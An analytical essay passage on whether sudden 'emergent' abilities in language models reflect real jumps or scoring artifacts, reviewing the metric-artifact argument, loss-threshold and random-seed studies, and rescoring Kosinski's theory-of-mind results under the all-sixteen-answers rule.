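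Replacing right-or-wrong grades with the Brier score removes the sudden jump, but it doesn't make the result easy to forecast. The 2024 study tested this on five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, the researchers measured how closely a model's score followed the computation used in training. On one benchmark, ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer correlated with computation at above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the answer options reduced that share to 40 per cent. Switching from the rescaled probabilities to the Brier score made almost no difference, and switching to right-or-wrong grades reduced the correlations further.

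Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because both the Brier score and the grade depend on the balance of probability between the right answer and the wrong options. As models train on more computation, they usually give more probability to both, and the amount on the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude. Wei and colleagues had noticed something related in three multiple-choice tasks, where the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together up to a certain model size and then separated, and the grades rose as they separated. The 2023 paper claimed that continuous scores would show "smooth, continuous, predictable changes", but the follow-up by the same first author gives reason to doubt that the changes are predictable on multiple-choice tests.

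### Too few questions and too few large models

In the metric-artifact argument, the main cause of a sudden jump is the choice of score, but Schaeffer and colleagues name two other causes that add to the effect. One is having too few test questions to measure weak models. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest non-zero score is 1 per cent. The billion-parameter model in the table gets all five tokens right 0.7 per cent of the time, so it has about an even chance of scoring zero on such a test. A model a tenth of that size would succeed about once in seven million attempts. It would score zero on any practical test, and a researcher could easily conclude that it never succeeds when it actually succeeds very rarely.

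Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such rare successes without writing more questions. They had a model answer each question repeatedly until it succeeded once or twice, up to around 100,000 times, and divided successes by attempts to get its success rate. They trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. On tasks where ordinary testing gives small models a score of zero, they found success rates of around one in 100,000, which rose steadily with model size. They derived a formula of the same form as the one for L tokens above. From the smaller models, they predicted the 2.4-billion-parameter model's performance on a set of programming problems with an error of 0.05 per cent.

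Hu and colleagues confirm that too few attempts can make a weak ability look absent. They reject the other half of the argument, because a smoother score can't explain why the score people care about, such as the share of fully correct answers, rises so suddenly. Their method works only where a random guess almost never succeeds, a limit that matters for psychology. On a question with two options, a guess is right half the time, so repeated attempts mostly measure luck.

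The third cause is testing too few large models, which was also a problem with GPT-3's addition scores. A researcher who tested only the first and last models in the table would see the five-token score jump from 0.007 to 0.85. Very large models are expensive, so developers usually train few of them, and comparisons of psychological test scores across models have similar gaps.

### Testing the argument on arithmetic

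Schaeffer and colleagues first tested these ideas on the GPT-3 models, which the public could query and whose skill at arithmetic was a well-known example of emergence. The four available models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model two worked examples, then asked it to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers.

When answers had four or five digits, exact-match scores showed the familiar pattern, staying near zero and then rising steeply with model size. When the researchers scored the same answers by edit distance, performance improved smoothly with size. As answers went from one digit to five, accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as predicted. The researchers also generated many more problems to measure the weak models better, and all four models did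 better than chance even by exact match.

The comparison of scores is the strongest part of this experiment. Both curves come from the same answers, so the difference in steepness must come from the scoring. The evidence that the underlying improvement is smooth is weaker. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next one, so a curve through four points would look much the same if the models improved abruptly somewhere in that gap.

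### Rescoring the published cases

Other companies did not let outsiders query the models that supposedly showed emergence, so the second test used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that if an ability itself appears abruptly, the jump should show up under every reasonable score, whereas a jump created by the score should show up only under certain ones.

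To search for candidates, they used a formula from the developers of BIG-Bench. For a family of models ordered by size, with scores y₁, y₂ and so on, it is:

emergence score = sign × (max y − min y) / √(median of (y_i − y_{i−1})²)

The sign is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst, and negative otherwise. The fraction divides the total change by the typical step between neighbouring models. If five models score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 65 per cent, the total change is 63 points, the typical step is 1 point and the emergence score is 63. If they score 5, 20, 35, 50 and 65 per cent, the emergence score is 4. A steady climb gets a higher score when the family has more models, so the score can suggest emergence but can't establish it.

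Of the 39 preferred scores for BIG-Bench tasks, at most five showed any sign of emergence. Stanford HAI reported counts from the earlier preprint, in which 25 of 29 scores showed none. Because the formula only suggests emergence, Schaeffer and colleagues also used hand-assigned labels from *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. This list, by Wei, the first author of the paper that defined the term, includes 67 BIG-Bench tasks. By these labels, emergence appeared under four of the 39 scores, and two of them, the multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases.

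That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often tasks use each score and show no emergence. If most BIG-Bench tasks use one of these two scores, most emergent cases would fall under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about ten model families, there are so many combinations that some apparent jumps could occur by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, although their own figures multiply to 88,000.

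Some of the tasks labelled emergent test abilities that psychologists study. Wei and colleagues list "strange stories" and "social iqa" as emerging in the largest version of GPT-3, and "analogical similarity" in the largest PaLM model. When they sorted BIG-Bench tasks by keyword, analogical reasoning, social reasoning and emotional understanding were among the five keywords with the highest share of emergent tasks. Most keywords had fewer than 20 tasks, so these shares are based on small counts, and the labels depended on what two of the researchers agreed to call "near-random".

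Rescoring offers better evidence than counting. BIG-Bench included the outputs of the LaMDA family, so Schaeffer and colleagues could take tasks on which LaMDA seemed emergent under the multiple-choice grade and rescore the same models with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. As with arithmetic, the models had not changed, and BIG-Bench already offered the Brier score. However, the result covers only one model family, and other researchers later found turning points that remain under the Brier score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), for example, describes them on two large multiple-choice benchmarks.

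### Making jumps on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues also reasoned that if a score can create a jump, they should be able to produce one in vision models, where they knew of no abrupt gains. In the first experiment, they trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new score, the share of images whose error was below a fixed cut-off. For certain cut-offs, this score rose sharply at a particular network size.

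Two further experiments applied the all-or-nothing rule to image recognition. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, learned to classify handwritten characters from many alphabets, and an older type of image network learned to recognize handwritten digits. Each improved gradually when the researchers scored one image at a time, but seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when it had to get every image in a set right. For the digits, the sets contained six, eight or ten images. The arithmetic is the same as for tokens. A network that gets 70 per cent of single digits right will get ten in a row right about 3 per cent of the time, and one that gets 99 per cent right will do so about 90 per cent of the time.

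These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can create an apparent jump in quite different networks. But the researchers chose the rule and the cut-off knowing that the underlying improvement was smooth, so the experiments can't show that any published jump in a language model arose this way. Testing that requires rescoring the language models themselves.

### What the argument claims

The claim is that, for a particular task and model family, a researcher can score the same answers, or the same probabilities, with a metric that shows a jump or one that doesn't. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some abilities reported as emergent "appear to be mirages", but they write that their paper should not be taken to show that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They allow that some abilities might appear abruptly for other reasons. One rival theory is that the loss curve sometimes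 changes slope suddenly. Another is that networks learn in small discrete pieces, and that a task becomes possible once a network is large enough to have learned every piece the task requires.

The news coverage went further, with Stanford HAI telling readers that they need not worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-like abilities). A result about scoring arithmetic and BIG-Bench tasks can't support such a general reassurance, especially since the researchers had no access to several of the models with reported jumps, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, the survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, also concludes that graded scores smooth out some jumps but not others.

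The argument also does not show that the graded score is the correct one. A person who needs a sum gains little from an answer with one wrong digit, so the model's usefulness to that person may really change quite suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on what people want from the model, and say they know of no studies of whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind. They dispute the inference that a sudden change in the score means a sudden change in the model.

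### How this can affect one-word answers

Many answers in psychological tests are a single word, such as "popcorn" or "chocolate", or the name of a room. Exact-match scoring of one word depends on only one or a few tokens, so it can't produce the effect seen with five-digit sums. Scoring these tests can produce a jump in two other ways.

An experimenter may give credit only if a model answers every question in a set correctly. The L in the formula then counts answers instead of tokens, and a model that answers most of the questions correctly may still score close to zero. Kosinski, for example, gave credit for a false-belief task only if a model got all sixteen linked questions right. How much the rule lowers the score depends on whether the model's mistakes are scattered among the questions or one misunderstanding causes several of them.

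An experimenter may also record only the option the model chose, such as one of the two rooms in Hagendorff's burglar scenario. The probability that models assign to one room could rise from 0.1 to 0.45 over several generations without changing the recorded choice, and a further small rise past 0.5 would then reverse it. Hagendorff's items were variants of a few basic scenarios, so many of them might well pass 0.5 at about the same time.

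## Jumps that remain under graded scores, and other replies

In the 2024 Quanta Magazine article *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic praised Schaeffer and colleagues for separating the parts of multistep tasks, but he didn't think their argument explained every jump. Some jumps remain, he said, even when the model has only one step to predict or the score is continuous. Several experiments support him, though some of them found changes less dramatic than a jump.

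### A turning point at one level of loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and three colleagues ran a large test of this kind. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each model roughly every 43 billion tokens, and tested each copy on twelve sets of questions. They plotted the scores against training loss instead of the number of parameters, because a small model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less.

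At the same loss, models of different sizes got nearly the same scores. On eight of the twelve sets, including questions about a passage and choosing the likeliest next event in an everyday scene, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 (a typical probability of 0.11 for the right next token), after which their scores began to climb. These four harder sets were MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from history to law, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and two sets of school mathematics problems, one in English and one in Chinese. Another 28 smaller models, each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

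To test the metric-artifact argument, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two graded scores, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability of the correct option began to rise at the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score started to improve earlier, which looks like the gradual progress that Schaeffer and colleagues described, but some of that improvement requires no knowledge. On four-option questions, a model that puts all its probability on option A whatever the question scores 0 on the quarter it gets right and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, half the error. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model connects questions with answers, and the models got there only after the loss had passed the threshold.

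The probability of the correct option doesn't have this weakness. If each letter is correct equally often, any model that ignores the question averages exactly 0.25, however it divides its probability among the letters.

Du and colleagues think the same problem affects the rescored LaMDA results. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, since the smallest model's score on one task would otherwise be implausibly good. If so, a model that gave every option equal probability would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.19 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five, and only the largest LaMDA model does better than that. Much of the smooth improvement in those curves would then have come from models that did no better than chance.

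These results are good evidence that an ability can be absent, by a graded score, over a long stretch of training. They are weaker evidence that abilities appear suddenly, because the scores climbed gradually after the threshold. Extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would have given wrong predictions, but the models didn't go from guessing to mastery in one step. The researchers used graded scores only for the two multiple-choice sets. They scored the mathematics problems by exact match with the final answer, so the original objection could still apply to those.

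### Defining emergence by loss

Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. When the amount of training text is fixed, a model's loss depends on its number of parameters N roughly as follows:

L(N) = L_∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here L_∞ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model, and N₀ and α (now a positive number) come from fitting the curve. If an ability needs a loss below some threshold η, it appears once N is larger than N₀(η − L_∞)^(−1/α). A smooth decline in loss can therefore produce a size threshold. Suppose L_∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.25. An ability that needs a loss of 2.2 then appears at 16 times N₀, and one that needs 2.1 appears at 39 times N₀. The size threshold also moves when developers train on more text, which would help to explain why Wei and colleagues found no fixed size at which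 an ability appears.

The new definition only works for models trained on similar text. Du and colleagues point out that loss depends on the training text and on how a program splits text into tokens, so the values for models from different developers are not directly comparable. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, think a 2025 experiment by Elhady and colleagues contradicts the loss account outright. Elhady's group continued training Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to teach it Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. One version trained only on the new language, and another trained on a mix that included 20 per cent English. The two reached almost the same loss on unseen text in the new language but differed by up to seven percentage points on multiple-choice tests. In Basque, the version that kept some English gained eight points between training steps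 2,000 and 4,000, while the other made no such jump.

This conflict is smaller than the survey suggests, because Du and colleagues held the training text fixed and the Llama experiment varied it. The experiment does show that two models with the same loss on one kind of text can have quite different abilities. It also shows the effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described. The version without English almost immediately started to lose its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the decline did not become large enough to change its choices until around step 3,000.

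### The same training, different outcomes

Most published curves show one trained model at each size, but training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines the parameters' starting values and the order in which the model sees the training text. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites an experiment in which changing a single starting value by about one part in ten billion affected a network as much as choosing all the starting values afresh. He argues that abilities emerge from the dynamics of such sensitive systems, and that people disputing scores and loss thresholds overlook this.

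Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured how much the random seed matters. They taught small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answers backwards, and tested them on 40 digits. At each size they trained 200 networks that differed only in the seed. At many sizes, the networks split into one group that could add the longer numbers and another that mostly couldn't. The most common result jumped from low to high at a certain size, while the average rose more gradually. The share of networks that got at least 20 per cent of the long sums right also rose more gradually, apart from one step.

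Suppose a developer trains one model at each of four increasing sizes, and the chance of learning a skill at those sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. In about 54 per cent of such series, the smaller models fail and all the larger ones succeed, so the developer sees a clean jump. The jump can come at any of three places, though, and in many other series the skill appears, disappears and returns. In a similar counting task, Zhao and colleagues could draw either a sharp jump or a nearly straight line through models of increasing size, depending on which seed they chose.

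Zhao and colleagues then replaced exact match with a graded score. For each sum, they took the loss on the digit that the network found hardest, a continuous counterpart of requiring every digit to be right. The two groups remained, so the scoring rule had not created them. The sudden change came between two layers, where no network could learn the method, and three, where some could. The share that succeeded then grew slowly, and the most common result changed only at larger sizes. A researcher who trained one network per size would probably overestimate the size the skill requires.

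Training hundreds of large language models would cost far too much, so the researchers next used the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available family. They replaced the last part of each network with random values and retrained it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10 per cent, one group of copies stayed near zero while the other scored 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, every copy scored around chance or better. The larger model reliably reached that level with 10 per cent. The loss on MMLU answers was also unevenly clustered at the 10 per cent mixture, while the loss on ordinary text formed a single smooth group.

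Zhao and colleagues attribute the score of zero, which is worse than guessing, to format. The unsuccessful copies didn't produce a valid answer letter, and many of the successful ones had learned to produce one without knowing much about the subject. So part of the "ability" that emerged was the ability to take the test. This might also partly explain the turning point at a loss of 2.2, since a model has to connect letters with options before its knowledge can affect its score. But format can't be the whole explanation, because the reading test in Du and colleagues' study had a similar multiple-choice format and improved from the start.

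These experiments used small networks. The addition models took at most six hours to train on one graphics processor, and replacing part of a network and retraining it is only a stand-in for training a whole language model from scratch. We don't know whether runs of a model the size of GPT-3 would split in the same way, though larger networks did not always behave more uniformly. In a test of turning English statements into questions, most three-layer networks got about 70 per cent right. Most six-layer networks got everything right, but some got everything wrong because they had learned a simpler, incorrect rule.

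### Thresholds in still smaller experiments

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci also describe a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into a large amount of web text. Below a certain share of biographies, the models remembered essentially none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. There was a similar threshold in model size, and both thresholds remained when the researchers measured the loss on unseen text. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model reduces its overall error most by using its capacity where it brings the largest gain per unit, so learning rare facts only becomes worthwhile once the model is big enough or the facts appear often enough. This is a better reply to the metric-artifact argument than an unexplained jump, because it gives a reason why a smooth total loss could hide an abrupt change in one part of it.

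Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for sudden changes in a model with 3.6 million parameters, about 1/48,000 as many as GPT-3. It learned to write one character at a time from about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare. They trained it from five different seeds and sampled its output during training. The loss fell smoothly throughout, but around the 250th of 600 training stages (epochs), the number of different nonsense words peaked and then collapsed, and the average length of real words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. Real words also began to appear at more regular intervals than chance would produce.

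Hong and Hong argue that several continuous measures changing together count against a metric artifact. But all of their measures rely on sorting words into real and nonsense, and a word counts as real only if it exactly matches a word in the training text. One wrong letter in "you" makes it count as nonsense. By default, the program also picked the most likely character each time, so a small change in probability could switch its choice. Exact matching and always picking the most likely character can both turn gradual progress into a jump, and Schaeffer and colleagues would predict a smooth loss alongside such jumps. The study also followed only one size of model through training, so it provides little evidence about what happens as models get larger.

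### A formula that can miss a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues searched BIG-Bench for jumps with their emergence score, which divides the total change in a model family's scores by the typical step between models. In their survey, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci say that Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if this score was above 100, a threshold the survey's authors consider too strict. They give the example of a family of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The total change is 85 points and the steps are 5, 10 and 70, with a median of 10, so the emergence score is 8.5.

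Most people would call a rise from 20 to 90 per cent a jump, but the formula gives it less than a tenth of the required value. The survey suggests that values between 20 and 100 might also count, but the survey's own example would fail that test too. The result depends heavily on which models the developers happened to train. If they add three small models to the same family, so that the scores become 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the typical step shrinks to about 1.6 and the result rises to 54, even though the last three models are unchanged.

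This weakens the finding that at most five of 39 BIG-Bench scores showed any sign of emergence. It doesn't affect the LaMDA rescoring or the second count, which used labels Wei had assigned by hand. The survey's example doesn't prove a sudden change, because the last model might be ten times larger than the one before it or only slightly larger.

In their survey, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci also object to how Schaeffer and colleagues drew one of their arithmetic graphs, which plots exact-match accuracy on a logarithmic axis. On such an axis, a rise from 1 to 10 per cent takes up as much space as a rise from 10 to 100. The GPT-3 models seem to improve steadily on this graph, but on some of the longer answers accuracy still goes from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent between the last two model sizes. Berti and colleagues call this a large jump however it is plotted. The gain is certainly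 large, but the wide gap in size between those two models leaves open whether it was sudden.

### When only the whole answer counts

Quanta Magazine reports that Jason Wei replied to the metric-artifact argument by saying the earlier findings were sound because only the right answer matters in arithmetic. Sanmi Koyejo, the senior researcher on the 2023 paper, defended partial credit, noting that one can ask how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. Quanta gives the example of 100 plus 278, for which 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34.

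An answer can have nearly all the right digits and still be far from the correct value. The answers 376 and 278 each have one wrong digit, so they have the same edit distance from 378, though one is off by 2 and the other by 100. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci give a more extreme case, in which a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 is one token away from being right but off by 7,000. Edit distance may show that a model is learning to produce digits in the right places, but that isn't the same as learning to add.

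The reply is stronger for tasks with many steps. If a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes the job about 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it finishes 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it finishes 82 per cent. Someone who wants to know whether the system can do the job needs the completion rates, and their rapid rise is as real as the slow rise in accuracy per step. A safety researcher worried about a harmful task would reasonably want the all-or-nothing score too.

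None of this contradicts Schaeffer and colleagues, who object only to inferring a sudden change inside the model from the rapid rise. The score for each step is better evidence of whether such a change occurred.

### Fitting a curve and forecasting one

Koyejo told Quanta that the transition "is much more predictable than people give it credit for." Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, replied that the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump or when, so the abilities are "still unpredictable" in that sense. A smooth curve fitted to finished results shows that someone could have drawn it in advance, but a successful forecast requires choosing the score and the curve before testing the larger model.

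Smooth improvement can still be hard to predict. The survey describes a 2025 study in which Sun and Wang examined two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 openly available models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. However, several of the continuous curves rose and fell in waves, and further gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters for the easier tests and 84 billion for the harder ones. The study is a poor test of suddenness within one family, because its method fits smooth curves and pooling models from many families would blur jumps that came at different sizes. It is better evidence of unpredictability. Schaeffer's 2024 follow-up also found multiple-choice scores difficult to predict, even with the Brier score.

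Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci review several attempts to do better. OpenAI reported that it could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computation, but it didn't disclose the method and acknowledged that some abilities remained unpredictable. Chen and colleagues (2024) first predicted a model's loss from the computation used in training, then predicted its test scores from the loss. Their relative errors were 5 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 10 per cent for one with 13 billion. This approach can forecast past a threshold only if some of the models used for the second step have already crossed it. In the study by Du and colleagues, every model with a loss above 2.2 scored at about chance level on MMLU, so nobody could have found the turning point from those models' scores alone.

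Snell and colleagues (2024) used small models that still fail at a task to predict when larger ones would succeed without being trained on it. They trained the small models directly on the task, which makes the improvement appear at a smaller size, and based their estimates on that shift. The method worked on benchmarks where others had already reported emergence, but only for models up to about four times the scale of the ones Snell and colleagues had. Wu and Lo (2024) sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions first fell and then rose, while scores on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. These movements cancelled out in the average, which looked flat until both groups improved together. Forecasts based on these patterns were more accurate than the usual S-shaped curves, but Wu and Lo needed earlier results to decide which questions were hard.

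Gu and colleagues went furthest towards predicting a threshold. Their capacity account implies that the number of times a fact must appear in the training text for a model to learn it falls as a power of the model's size, and they checked this on the invented biographies and on facts from Wikipedia in several open model families. A developer who knew the training text could estimate which facts a model of a given size would learn. Nobody has a comparable count for an ability such as following a character's mistaken belief, because it isn't clear which passages in the training text would teach it.

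## Theory of mind: what changes when sixteen answers must all be right

In Kosinski's study of mistaken beliefs, the same model's score fell sharply when the test changed. He posted seven versions of the paper between February 2023 and November 2024. In the first, the GPT-3 variant text-davinci-003 solved about 93 per cent of his tasks, which he compared to the performance of nine-year-old children. In the last, it solved 20 per cent. Between those versions, he corrected the stories, added true-belief controls, and raised the number of right answers needed for one point from six to sixteen.

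### The scores from version to version

In the February 2023 version, Kosinski gave nine models 40 tasks, half about mislabelled containers and half about moved objects. After each story, the model completed three sentences, each without access to its earlier answers. In the popcorn story, the first sentence was about the bag's contents, and the second began "She believes that the bag is full of". In the third, Sam was delighted to have found the bag because she loved eating a food that the model had to name. Kosinski included the third sentence because the word "believes" in the second might itself suggest that the belief is wrong. The model then completed the same sentences for a story with popcorn and chocolate swapped. It earned the point only if all six answers were right.

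In March 2023 Kosinski added GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The final version of his study covers eleven models and has eight stories per task: a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and a reversed copy of each. The model completes two sentences per story and must get all sixteen right to earn a point for the task. The full set has 640 questions.

The table shows the share of tasks three of the models solved and the age of the children who seemed to perform similarly. The August 2023 scores appear in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, and the corresponding ages appear in *Making sense of transformer success*.

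| Model | February 2023 | March 2023 | August 2023 | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70% (age 7) | 70% (age 6) | 10% | 5% |
| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | 93% (age 9) | 90% (age 7) | 35% (age 3) | 20% (age 3) |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Not yet released | 95% (above age 7) | 90% (age 7) | 75% (age 6) |

The scores of the two GPT-3 variants fell much further than GPT-4's. Some of GPT-4's drop may be due to a change in the model, because the first figure is for the March 2023 release and the final one is for the June release.

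*Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* uses "accuracy" for its August figures, which are percentages of whole tasks solved. A score of 10 per cent on single questions would be far worse than guessing, because each question has two likely answers. On whole tasks, 10 per cent is far better than guessing, because a model that guessed would get even six answers in a row right less than 2 per cent of the time.

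In the first version of his paper, Kosinski dated theory-of-mind ability to 2022, yet he also reported that text-davinci-001, from May 2020, solved about 30 per cent of the tasks. In the March version he raised that model's score to about 40 per cent and moved the cut-off to 2020. In the final version he writes that older models solved no tasks. So the date at which the ability seems to appear depends on the version of the test.

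The published title also drops the words "may have spontaneously emerged", though the claim remains in the abstract as an "intriguing possibility".

Not all researchers cite Kosinski's updated results. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still gives 93 per cent and the comparison with nine-year-olds, in a section that treats the spontaneous emergence of theory of mind as part of the theoretical basis for using language models in psychological measurement. Keller and Eisenmann use the later comparison of GPT-4 with six-year-olds, as does *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), which calls Kosinski's conclusion controversial.

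### Comparing models with children

Some of the change in the models' matching ages came from a change in the data on children. In February 2023, Kosinski took his figures for children from a 2012 study by Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter, in which five-year-olds scored 43 per cent. In March he switched to a 2001 meta-analysis by Wellman, Cross and Watson, in which children aged three and a half scored 43 per cent. Text-davinci-002 solved 70 per cent of the tasks in both versions, yet its matching age fell from seven to six. Text-davinci-003's score fell by about three percentage points, and its matching age fell by two years.

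The comparison is also between scores that measure different things. The children in those studies did not take Kosinski's test, and Kosinski points out that the models, unlike the children, had to solve several variants of a task to earn a point. If a six-year-old answered 75 per cent of ordinary false-belief questions correctly and made mistakes at random, the child would get sixteen answers in a row right about 1 per cent of the time. GPT-4 did so on 75 per cent of the tasks.

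Children's mistakes may not be random, though. If three quarters of the children understand mistaken beliefs and always answer correctly, and the rest never do, the group would still score 75 per cent under the strict rule. Only a study that gave children the same sixteen questions could show whether their mistakes are closer to this pattern or to random ones. The true-belief controls would probably lower children's scores too, since research cited by Kosinski found that four-to-six-year-olds make mistakes when a character's belief is correct.

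He lists other reasons why the written test is harder than the usual one. Children get drawings, toys or puppets, and often have to answer only yes or no, while a model has to produce the right word from the text alone. But a language model has read far more stories than any child, so it isn't obvious which of them has the easier test overall. "The level of a six-year-old" is a loose analogy, and the three-year gap between the youngest and oldest ages in the table for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 in February and March is too small to mean much.

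### What sixteen right answers imply about one

If a task counts as solved only when all sixteen answers are right, the expected share of tasks solved is *p*^16, where *p* is now the chance of getting one answer right. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the questions are equally hard. Under the same assumptions, the sixteenth root of each of Kosinski's final scores gives the model's accuracy on a single answer.

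| Model | Tasks solved out of 40 | Share of tasks | Single answers right, if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 2 | 5% | 83% |
| text-davinci-003 | 8 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 30 | 75% | 98% |

The share of tasks solved rose by 15 percentage points from the first model to the second and by another 55 with GPT-4, but the share of single answers that were correct rose by almost equal amounts, 7.5 and 7.8 points. The apparent leap to GPT-4 is therefore what steady improvement would look like under this scoring rule. The improvement was still large, since on these assumptions the error rate on single answers fell from about 10 per cent in the second model to about 2 per cent in GPT-4.

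The rule hides even more at the bottom of the scale. A model that gets 75 per cent of single answers right would solve about 1 per cent of the tasks, so on a test with 40 tasks it would score zero about two times in three. A model that gets 80 per cent right would still score zero about one time in three. The statement that smaller and older models "solved no tasks" could therefore describe a model that answers at random or one that gets three quarters of its answers right. Two zeros don't show whether GPT-1 and the first large GPT-3 model differed at all.

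### Longer tasks or harder questions?

If the extra answers had been the only change between versions, we could also use the formula to predict the final sixteen-answer scores by raising the early six-answer scores to the power 16/6.

| Model | March 2023 score, six answers | Expected with sixteen answers | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 70% | 39% | 5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 90% | 76% | 20% |
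| GPT-4 | 95% | 87% | 75% |

The two GPT-3 variants' scores fell much further than this, so the new questions must have been harder for them. Length alone explains 14 of the 70 points that text-davinci-003 lost.

Two charts in Kosinski's supplement help show where the rest of the drop came from. Text-davinci-003 solved 90 per cent of the original false-belief tasks. After Kosinski corrected the tasks on the advice of peer reviewers, it solved 60 per cent, even without the true-belief controls. Each corrected task required four right answers instead of six, so under the formula the score should have risen to about 93 per cent.

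One possible reason is that the sentences changed. The final version tests the character's belief with one sentence per story, and in the popcorn task that sentence is about a phone call to a friend and doesn't contain the word "believes". Text-davinci-003 had done better with the direct wording. In the original popcorn story, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 per cent after "She believes that the bag is full of" and 82 per cent after the sentence about what Sam loves eating.

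When Kosinski also counted the true-belief controls, the model's score fell again, from 60 to 20 per cent. This drop is close to what scattered mistakes would produce, so it does not show that the model had been following a rule such as "the character is always wrong". Requiring sixteen correct answers instead of four would by itself reduce 60 per cent to 0.6^4, or about 13 per cent, which is five of the 40 tasks. The model solved eight, and if its true rate were 13 per cent, it would solve eight or more about one time in seven.

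A specific weakness would fit the same scores. Suppose that, in the tasks where text-davinci-003 passed the false-belief stories, it only ever missed one particular control question, and missed it two thirds of the time. It would again solve 20 per cent of the tasks, but a single consistent misunderstanding would lead to very different conclusions about what the model had learned than scattered slips would. Kosinski made the models' responses public, and counting the mistakes by type of story would distinguish the two explanations.

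### A model that repeats the label

A simple average of all the answers would avoid the false zeros, but it would also give credit to a model that doesn't track anyone's beliefs, which is a worse fault. Such a model could tell what is in the bag, but answer every question about Sam's belief with the word on the label.

| Story | What the bag holds | What Sam believes |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Right | Right |
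| Control in which the label is correct | Right | Right |
| Control in which Sam looks inside first | Right | Wrong |
| Other control in which she learns the contents | Right | Wrong |

This model gets six of the eight answers right, and twelve of sixteen when the reversed stories are included, for an average of 75 per cent. It would have solved every container task under the February 2023 rules, because those tasks had no controls. It solves none under the final rules, which require all sixteen answers to be right.

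A model that always names the contents of the bag does even better on average. In all three controls Sam's belief is true, so naming the contents answers both questions correctly. The model fails only the belief question in the false-belief story and its reversed copy, so it gets fourteen of sixteen right, or 88 per cent. That is nearly as high as the average text-davinci-003 would have if its mistakes were scattered.

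This is a good reason for Kosinski's strict rule. A test of whether a model follows beliefs has to check that its answers change when the belief changes and stay the same when it doesn't, and the model earns a point for the set only if it does both. But the same strictness makes it hard to tell whether the ability arrived suddenly, because progress below about 80 per cent accuracy on single answers leaves the score close to zero.

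Researchers could avoid the choice by comparing probabilities within pairs of stories. For each pair, they would subtract the probability of the label word in the control from its probability in the false-belief story. A model that always repeats the label or always names the contents would score zero. A model that follows Sam's belief perfectly would score 100 percentage points, and a partly successful one would score somewhere in between.

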